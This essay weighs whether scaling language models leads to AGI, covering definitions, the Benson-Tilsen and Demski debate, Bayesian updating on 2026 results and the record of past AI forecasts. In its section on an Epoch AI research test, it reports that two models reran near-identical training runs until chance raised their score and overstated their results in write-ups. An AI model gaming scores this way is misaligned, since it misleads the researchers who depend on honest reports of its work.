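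In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, because enough training can make a system skilled at any known task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's latest test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the difference to the harness. But a person who lost their train of thought after every move would play badly too, so it isn't obvious which test is fairer. Even a perfect score on these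 games wouldn't show that a system can learn every human skill, as the definition requires.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use psychologists' tests of people, organised by Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were narrower than well-educated people overall, though far better at some tasks. In general knowledge, for example, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, culture, for an ordinary average of 80 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages such scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so a very low score in any area sharply lowers the result. GPT-4's 80 becomes 6.3. GPT-5, with 50 for culture, gets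 90 by the first method and 87 by the second. Both papers predate Astra, so its profile is an open question.

OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI has a test of such work, GDPval, but reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models, including Astra's successor, met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research group is a tiny part of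 the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work would probably have done better.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| People can't tell it from a person in conversation | Almost certainly AGI |
| Does almost all cognitive tasks an ordinary person can | A strong case that it is AGI |
| As good as most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks | Probably just short |
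| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Excellent on one set of games, unproven for skills in general |
| Matches a well-educated adult across the range of mental abilities | Unscored; GPT-5 fell short |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI; Epoch's results suggest that Astra falls short |

### The argument that AGI is already here

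Months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that existing language models already had human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of the comment along with philosophers' replies.

Chen and his co-authors start from the breadth definition and reject several requirements that they think people wrongly add to it. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, and that it doesn't require a human-like mechanism or superhuman ability. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first requires adequate conversation, the second requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary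 discoveries, which very few people ever make. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers. People credit one another with intelligence on weaker evidence, without looking inside anyone's head, so Chen and his co-authors see no reason to demand more of a machine.

They answer several objections by analogy. An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent, so a machine needn't set its own goals. Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence, so a machine needn't move. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year, so slow learning doesn't rule out intelligence, a reply that amounts to rejecting Chollet's definition.

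The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that the comment changes its standard. It defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to require the human abilities that involve a body. The four could fix this by limiting "cognitive tasks" to those that need no movement, but someone who wanted a different verdict could limit the term differently. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another shift, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This shift matters because many readers associate "AGI" with machines that can take over most work, which the comment doesn't try to show.

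Tim Maudlin, also a philosopher, objects that intelligence can't consist of behaviour. An enormous look-up table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and no one would call the table intelligent. Behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else people know. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. Maudlin seems right about evidence, but we can learn less about language models from the table, because it would be larger than the visible universe. A network of feasible size can't have stored a reply to every conversation, so it must produce its replies in some other way, and Maudlin's example leaves open whether that counts as intelligence.

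Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that "general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and his co-authors make their case only by redefining it. They cite a comparison in which models often rated news sources as people did, but stayed confident where people withheld judgement because the evidence was thin. They also play down models' solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly rapid search through known techniques. That point is weaker now that AI systems have solved much more prominent problems. The evidence of misplaced confidence supports their argument better, because a system that can't detect when a task is beyond it is less useful in new situations.

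### Definitions that assign the burden

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci gave the most demanding reply. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), he argues we already know that statistical optimisation of token prediction produces a language model's behaviour, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

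No machine could meet that standard, because a computer's program and inputs account for everything it does. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it finds a proof, just as knowing that natural selection favours survival doesn't explain how an eye works. Vannacci grants that AGI may be possible in principle, but this definition gives believers a burden of proof that no evidence could meet.

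Chen and his co-authors shift the burden to doubters, who must show that a machine's behaviour is misleading if the same behaviour would be enough to show general intelligence in a person. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to resist this in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. A person who talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can usually recognise its structures in new places and adapt them. We can infer understanding from talk in people because they rarely acquire one without the other. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. This justifies asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person, particularly on long and unfamiliar tasks, but not for an unlimited amount.

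The definition someone uses also limits what they can conclude. If Astra passes as human in conversation, it may still be unable to replace an accountant, and that inability wouldn't refute Chen. It is a mistake to establish AGI in a weak sense and then claim the consequences of a strong one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this point to claims that take the well-educated adult as their standard. Anyone who uses that standard has to accept a comparison across the adult's full range of abilities, and the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested don't pass it. Forecasts also depend on the definition, since survey respondents give different dates when the wording changes.

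### Moving the goalposts

Believers often complain that doubters change the test whenever a machine passes it. The title of a 2024 blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, sums up this complaint. Doubters make the opposite complaint. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, for example, say that others have weakened the definition of general intelligence until current systems meet it.

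Replacing a test is often reasonable. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that it makes no sense in science to fix a single benchmark for an empirical question, since people need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. ARC Prize is on its third generation of tests and intends to keep changing them as AI improves, but the idea behind them, efficient learning of new skills, has stayed much the same since 2019. A new test of the same ability doesn't change the definition of intelligence, whereas requiring an additional ability because too many systems had passed would change it.

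Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *Rumors*, responded to Astra on the day of its release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called its ARC-AGI result great and impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus attached this prediction to what could look like a new goalpost, and Astra's 65% at Epoch the next month partly supports the prediction.

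The same result counted more heavily against the view that scaled-up networks can't form world models. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, felt vindicated, and he has a point about their usefulness. But anyone who doubted scaling because they thought training would never produce world models should now be less confident in that doubt, even if no one yet knows how robust Astra's are.

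### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen describes a principled way to change one's mind about a test. When a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that the model is more generally intelligent than they had expected. They should also conclude that the task requires less general intelligence than they had thought. Benson-Tilsen calls this second conclusion the "missing update" because people tend to leave it out.

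Bayes' theorem shows why both steps follow. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to a machine being generally intelligent and, independently, 80% to a certain task requiring general intelligence. A generally intelligent machine would be sure to do the task. Any other machine would have a 50% chance if the task doesn't require general intelligence, and none if it does. The probability that the machine succeeds is then

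$$0.10 + (0.90 \times 0.20 \times 0.50) = 0.19$$

The first term covers success through general intelligence, and the second covers success without it. If the machine does succeed,

$$P(\text{machine is general}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{0.10}{0.19} \approx 53\%$$

$$P(\text{task requires it}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.19} \approx 42\%$$

The probability that the machine has general intelligence has risen from 10% to 53%, and the probability that the task requires it has fallen from 80% to 42%. A believer who revises only the first probability, or a doubter who revises only the second, leaves out half of the update.

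Further evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the machine then fails a second task, which a generally intelligent machine would fail 10% of the time and any other machine 80% of the time. The probability that the machine is generally intelligent drops back to about 12%, and the probability that the first task required general intelligence drops to about 10%. Something similar happened with chess. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else, so people sensibly concluded that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

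Revising the definition of general intelligence becomes an evasion when someone does it after every success by a machine without ever raising their estimate of the probability that the machine is generally intelligent. This amounts to giving that possibility a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can change.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't go that far, and accepts that language models should somewhat shorten people's expectations of when AGI will come. But when a reader in the comments on *Views on when AGI comes* asked what specific ability would substantially change his mind, he answered that a model would have to understand things deeply enough to find new analogies, reshape its ideas to fit new constraints and draw out the implications of new evidence. He added that an example of a model making an analogy wouldn't impress him without more context, because he was looking for something he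 understood "at most pre-theoretically". This is candid, but it gives other people no way to tell when a model has met his standard. His definition of AGI does have visible consequences, since it requires very large effects on the world, produced in the same way that humanity has produced them, but those effects would appear too late to be much use as a warning.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Benson-Tilsen and the AI researcher Abram Demski, suggests a better test. Demski agrees with something like the missing update, and had expected such fluent conversation to come with much more "actual understanding". But Demski also considers a scenario with no missing update. Early aeroplanes were crude too, and the abilities people expected to accompany fluency may just arrive later. Both accounts fit a model that talks well and reasons badly, but if the missing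 abilities are only late, the gaps should close as models improve.

At least one gap has narrowed a great deal. In the debate, Demski complained that when models tried to prove a new theorem, they typically produced a plausible argument with a basic logical error. Models have since solved open problems by proving new theorems. Benson-Tilsen can still say, perhaps correctly, that proving theorems took less general intelligence than people thought. But by the reasoning above, he should also think it more likely than before that the models have some of what he thought was missing.

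### Arguing about named abilities

If theorem proving doesn't require general intelligence, many of the jobs and dangers that people worry about may not require it either. Benson-Tilsen notes that a fairly narrow AI could threaten everyone's survival if it found a way to manufacture things atom by atom. Some people therefore propose dropping the word "intelligence" and arguing only about specific abilities. Pinker would lose little by dropping it, because he considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless. A doubter would then have to name something important that machines won't do by a certain date, and a believer would have to name something important that they will do.

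A dispute about whether a language model has a specific ability can end more quickly than one about whether it understands English. In 2022 a critic wrote that no language model he had found could reliably say what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader gave GPT-3 each sentence five times and got ten correct answers.

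The proposal has drawbacks, though. People tend to name abilities that are easy to score, which are also the easiest for developers to train for. A list also leaves out skills nobody has thought of, and much of the value of general intelligence lies in being able to learn those.

Defining general intelligence as a list of abilities also leaves out how those abilities are connected. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the psychology of human testing, which has a definition of it. People's scores on very different mental tests tend to rise together, so their scores on a few tests help predict the rest. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 abilities a 95% chance of arriving by some date. The chance of having all 20 by then is about 36% if they arrive independently, but 95% if whatever produces one produces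 them all. Two people can therefore agree about every ability on the list and still disagree about AGI, because the scaling hypothesis depends on how far abilities improve together.

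## Whether past progress justifies predicting more

Most people who expect scaling to produce AGI rely on past progress rather than a theory. They argue that larger networks have kept gaining abilities, so they will probably gain the rest. In Patel's staged debate, Believer points out that benchmark scores rose steadily while computation grew by eight orders of magnitude, and expects them to keep rising over the next eight. Believer also compares scaling to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. No law of physics requires this growth to continue, but engineers have solved each practical problem that threatened to end it.

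The argument from past progress is inductive, meaning that it infers unobserved cases from observed ones. Almost every forecast relies on induction, so the lack of proof is no objection to this one. Its strength depends on whether the cause of the past trend will continue. A child who grows six centimetres a year won't be three metres tall at 40, because the process that makes children grow stops. To predict more progress from past progress, people need some idea of what produced it.

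### Extrapolating from school grades

Abram Demski began his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen by roughly matching language models to levels of schooling. He said GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-2 like a middle-school pupil in 2019, and GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020. GPT-4 reached undergraduate level in all subjects at once in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus reached graduate level in 2024. At that pace, AI would soon pass the best people in every field. Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level.

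Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* describes nearly the same sequence, from passing a fourth-grade exam to doing Nobel-worthy science. He says it would be "polite" of AI to advance this way, but that forecasters can't count on it. Computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. Someone who didn't know how people mature would struggle to extrapolate even a child's progress, since nothing about an eight-year-old shows that they are a third of the way to being able to start a business. Karnofsky finds that AI researchers disagree so much about which systems are impressive that they would fiercely dispute any labeling of a progress chart's vertical axis.

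He prefers to extrapolate underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of models. His analogy is water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and isn't bubbling, but will bubble at 212. This works for water because people know its boiling point, but nobody knows the corresponding number for AI. A forecaster can therefore predict how large models will be in 2030 much more reliably than what they will be able to do.

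Benson-Tilsen replied to the argument about school grades by saying that people had written nearly all the training data. A network that learns by imitating people could easily stop improving somewhere within the human range, and this would be no coincidence. Demski agreed that the point defeated his argument as he had written it.

### Human data and changes of method

Demski then rested his case on the developers' record of changing their methods. He described three kinds of training, each with a higher ceiling than the last:

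- Pretraining on text can at best produce what people are able to write in large quantities.
- Training on human ratings, which developers added for ChatGPT in 2022, is limited by people's ability to recognise a better answer. People can often recognise an answer they couldn't have produced.
- Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, which produced the "reasoning" models of 2024, is limited by what anyone can test. Tests can measure performance far above the human level.

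Demski imagined that methods like these might lead to the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. A system that reached it would answer questions better than any human expert, even if it never produced an original idea.

At the start of the debate, Demski gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, and during it he defended about 60% by 2030. By superintelligence he meant AI that can do almost anything better than people, a higher bar than AGI. But he gave it no more than a 10% chance of arriving by July 2030 if the only change were larger training runs, even runs 568 times as large. At least 50 of his 60 percentage points therefore depended on new methods, so his forecast does not support strict scaling.

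Benson-Tilsen answered with an analogy in which someone sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but engineers had to invent several other technologies first. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to keep improving in the same way, through ideas that nobody has had yet.

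The analogy weakens the case for strict scaling much more than the case for broad scaling. Moore's law, Believer's own example, lasted because engineers kept changing how they made chips. It supports an induction about what a well-funded field can achieve, not about any one method. Many more cases support that induction, but it is little help in predicting dates, because new methods arrive irregularly. Demski counted two major changes in about four years. At that rate, human researchers would make only one or two more before 2030, unless AI sped them up. When he worked through a plausible timeline near the end of the debate, he lowered his estimate to about 30%.

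### Benson-Tilsen's five steps

Benson-Tilsen summarised his own position as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge. General intelligence is therefore probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers have all or most of the ideas.
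4. People should therefore be fairly uncertain about when it will arrive, leaning somewhat towards sooner.
5. Such uncertainty means spreading the probability over a long period.

He gave less than a 4% chance of AGI by 2030 from the kind of work the leading laboratories were doing. In the comments he put his own estimate at about 1% or 0.5%. He thinks the missing ideas are of a kind that most researchers never have and a genius might have several times in a lifetime. Giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't produce such ideas ten times as fast.

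Demski accepted the first step but expected the ideas to be easier to find. He objected to the second step because the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off, even in a world full of bridge builders. Benson-Tilsen agreed that having builders makes a bridge much more likely. But he said that to predict they will finish one within a few years, a person has to know what the first bridge requires and should ideally have seen its core elements work.

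Demski is right that the second step doesn't follow. Training searches through an enormous number of possible networks for ones that perform well, whereas steel doesn't arrange itself. Benson-Tilsen answers that the search can find only what the architecture and the data allow. Human writing contains very little about how people think. Mathematicians, for example, publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts, the hunches and the combinations of ideas they dropped after a second. This is a good objection to pretraining alone, but it is weaker against reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own false starts and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer.

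### The demand for a justification

Benson-Tilsen complained that believers leave out the premise that would justify their induction. They observe that AI performs many new tasks, admit that it does badly on novel ones, and conclude that it will soon succeed on those too. This follows only if AI's successes have been getting more novel and creative. If AI had merely spread from familiar tasks to other familiar tasks, the trend would be weak evidence that it will succeed on unfamiliar ones.

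Demski replied that models were already slightly creative, so larger and better-trained ones should be more creative. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new label to something it already understood, and that a child who works out what a chair is before learning the word has done something harder.

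Demski also compared AI's abilities to water that had been rising exponentially behind a dam, from under an inch to several feet, and worried that it would soon spill over. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water had risen recently because another dam upstream had just opened all the way. The upstream water stood for human data, which couldn't be released twice. Demski answered that this flood wasn't over, and that it might burst a second dam if AI could combine every good idea in the existing research literature.

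In Benson-Tilsen's version of the argument, the trend was caused by human data, which is running out. That is a valid kind of reason to distrust an induction, but it depends on human data having been almost the only cause. Reinforcement learning had also become a cause by the time of the debate, and the abilities that models have gained since then can be used to test how much it can add.

Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live discussion, raised another objection. He said that Demski could suggest a repair for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect further weaknesses that no one had thought of. Demski replied that capability researchers can fail as often as they like, because they can always try again. Demski added that they also don't need to fix everything themselves, because AI could fix the rest if it became good enough at research.

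Unlimited retries are a good reason to expect success eventually, but not by 2030. If ten serious weaknesses remain and each takes two years to fix, fixing them one at a time will take 20 years. Demski's short timeline therefore requires either that few weaknesses remain or that AI fixes them much faster than people do. Benson-Tilsen doubted that AI would more than double the speed of the research that matters.

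Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreed in much the same way about data. People learn a language from far less text than a model needs, which Benson-Tilsen took as a sign of missing ideas. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2 with about as much text as a person learns from. Benson-Tilsen asked why that was impressive when current models do much better. The result refutes the claim that such networks can't learn language from so little text, but it leaves open whether they could learn the rest of what people know from as little data.

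### The Riemann hypothesis

Benson-Tilsen predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't independently do insightful science or invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. He also thought they probably wouldn't match the models of the time with 300 times less training data, a figure he later said should have been 1,000 or 3,000. Demski expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a clever PhD student interesting. He also thought that a model getting better at proofs would eventually have to invent new abstractions.

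On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent programs checked the proof within a day, and it is correct.

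Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with excellent records had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem, a group of famous problems that includes this one, would be solved by the end of the year. In August, three months before the proof, an unreleased Claude had tried and failed, though Anthropic reported that it found a new related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

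A result that surprises both sides can still favour one of them if it was more likely on that side's view. Suppose the proof had a 10% chance of appearing by the end of 2026 if the laboratories' work is nearly enough for AGI, and a 2% chance if several deep ideas are missing. The proof would then favour Demski's side by a likelihood ratio of 5.

It would be higher if Claude had worked alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude suggested a key step near the end. The originality of the ideas is also hard to judge. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages,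 which Alpöge called slop. Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude found one, but nobody can yet say how much of it was Claude's. The proof is therefore some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts that models invent on their own, but it doesn't clearly refute it.

The proof should also lower people's estimates of how much general intelligence such a proof requires, which is the "missing update" mentioned earlier. Williams says AI's ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

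### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It measures the share of projects they complete at least as well as a professional. When the index launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model.

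AI's odds of success on a freelance project rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If they rose by the same factor again, the score would reach about 95% at the end of 2027. This is a small example of the inductive argument, and it has the usual weakness that the projects AI still fails may be harder in some way that its earlier successes don't reveal. Freelance projects are also more self-contained than most jobs.

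Benson-Tilsen's view doesn't make this rise very improbable. He wrote in the comments that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI soon replaced some people in customer relations or in jobs like managing vending machines, because reinforcement learning would pick up fairly easy gains. But few people on either side predicted such a fast rise. If the rise had a probability of 30% on Demski's view and 20% on Benson-Tilsen's, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5.

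### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether AI can come up with a new idea in AI research, which is closer to the centre of the dispute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

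Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for this and excluding improvements outside the rules. Fable 5 didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

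Benson-Tilsen would have expected this, since he thinks models recombine what they have learned without having ideas of their own. But the human technique was an ordinary advance rather than a rare insight, so the failure is better evidence of the models' present level than of how fundamental their missing abilities are. Demski's view doesn't require models to invent methods by 2026, because in his scenario people have the ideas and AI carries them out cheaply.

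Another part of the test counts more strongly against that scenario. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training and showed signs of having memorised it, but neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. If models can't reliably implement a published idea, the surge in easily produced implementations that Demski expects hasn't started, at least for this kind of research. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have.

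Suppose a failure like this has a 60% chance of happening if present work is nearly enough, and a 90% chance if deep ideas are missing. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, which slightly favours Benson-Tilsen's view.

| Result | Probability if present lab work is close to enough | Probability if several deep ideas are missing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | 10% | 2% | 5 |
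| The best score on the Remote Labor Index passes 40% by the end of 2026 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Models fail to match a recent human training method in October 2026 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

These figures are only illustrations. If the three results are independent given either view, the ratios multiply to 5. A person who started at 30% for Demski's side should move to about 68%, and a person who started at 4% should move to about 17%. If the ratio for the Riemann proof were 2 instead of 5, they would reach about 46% and 8%. In either case, the first person's odds remain about ten times the second's, because the evidence multiplies both by the same factor. Agreeing about recent results therefore won't end the dispute if the two began far apart.

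The choice of results matters too, since counting only those on one side would give a misleading total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience. This supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that models don't reshape their concepts to fit new situations. On the other side, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

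### How much of the gain was scaling

A clean test of strict scaling would involve training the same design with the same method at several sizes and comparing the results. None of the three results comes from such a test. Alpöge and Claude benefited from reinforcement learning, a lot of computing while the model worked, a program that checks proofs, and a human expert's guidance. Three months is also a short time for a much larger training run, so something other than size probably accounts for much of the change between Claude's failure in August and the proof in November.

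Scores on the Remote Labor Index also reflect a mix of model size, training and tools. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. The scores alone can't show whether a bigger network, better training or better tools explains the gap.

The gains are therefore good evidence for scaling in the broad sense but only weak evidence for the strict version. They are compatible with Demski's low estimate for larger training runs alone. They also support Benson-Tilsen's claim that progress comes from new ideas, though those so far have been more modest than the ones he thinks are needed.

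It therefore matters whether people or AI will find the next methods. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Demski could take this as a sign that AI is already speeding up the search for new methods. Benson-Tilsen could reply that Anthropic's claim leaves out paradigm shifts, which are what he thinks is missing.

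### The optimists of 1956 to 1973

Doubters often point out that AI researchers have made confident predictions before. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

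The record of AI predictions is bad, but not as bad as people often claim. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage in work that required flexibility, such as some kinds of manual labour and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained so many errors that Muehlhauser doubts its accuracy.

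In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The majority who expected it by 2022 were wrong, though under the most generous definitions of AGI they may have missed by only a few years.

Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The second boom, in the early 1980s, focused mostly on commercial programs for narrow tasks. About 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups of people. The claim that experts have always said AGI was 20 years away therefore rests largely on one generation of researchers, who used the same methods and made the same mistake.

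Early AI researchers wrongly inferred from their first successes that general intelligence would follow. Their programs did impressive things on small, simplified problems, and some researchers believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that the field seemed to be exploding when he first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, but that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." People who predict general intelligence today have much better evidence, because the same model can write software, prove theorems and design graphics. They could still repeat the old mistake if they assumed that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must have captured the core of human thought, as some of their predecessors assumed about chess.

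### The limits that sceptics named

Sceptics have also often been wrong, mainly about what neural networks couldn't do. In 2022 Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about whether larger language models would stop making silly mistakes. Two years earlier, Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's and haven't picked them up. Alexander found that GPT-3 answered most of them correctly, and that a newer version of GPT-3 could answer questions the original had missed. He predicted that the next models would fix most of the remaining mistakes. Marcus replied that developers might have trained their models on the published examples, and that anyone could still find new mistakes of the same kind.

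Marcus was right that fixing an example doesn't prove the underlying weakness is gone. But if critics need harder and harder examples to expose the weakness, it is shrinking. Alexander's prediction has held up well for questions like the one about the dry cleaner's.

Patel notes that Steven Pinker had listed features of language that networks of GPT-4's general kind supposedly couldn't represent, yet GPT-4 seemed at first glance to have none of these limits. Patel also cites Pinker's example of ChatGPT lacking common sense, which GPT-4 got right when it came out a month later. Patel observes that GPT-4's abilities could be explained as a huge store of phrases that will never generalise, but that no sceptic had used that explanation to predict them.

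In the same staged debate, Skeptic cited poor 2023 results on SWE-bench, the software repair test, as evidence that models were terrible at handling complex information over long tasks. GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. A May 2026 issue of Import AI gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's audit found faulty problems and signs of leaked solutions, so some of that rise isn't real, but those flaws can't plausibly explain all of it.

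Forecasters who belong to neither camp have also made consistent mistakes. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an AI forecasting tournament whose participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If this pattern is general, believers are right that AI will pass tests sooner than most people expect, and doubters are right that the wider effects will take longer.

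### What a failed prediction costs

A failed prediction is evidence against the reasoning behind it, and how strong the evidence is depends on how confident the prediction was. Suppose a critic might be a reliable judge of AI, whose confident predictions come true 90% of the time, or an unreliable one, whose predictions come true 50% of the time. An observer thinks the two equally likely. If one prediction fails, the probability that the critic is reliable becomes

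$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{(0.5 \times 0.1) + (0.5 \times 0.5)} \approx 17\%$$

Before the failure, the observer should have given the critic's next prediction a 70% chance of coming true. Afterwards, that should fall to about 57%. After three failures in a row, the probability that the critic is reliable is below 1%, and the observer should give the next prediction little more than a 50% chance. The same calculation applies to an optimist who keeps announcing dates.

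Failed predictions weaken a person's authority, but not arguments that others can check for themselves. If a critic with a terrible record published a valid proof that scaling must fail, the proof would be as good as anyone else's. A string of failed predictions also doesn't prove the opposite view. Simon's mistake about chess didn't show that computers would never win. Similarly, later models correctly answered Marcus's GPT-2 questions, but this didn't show that scaling would reach AGI.

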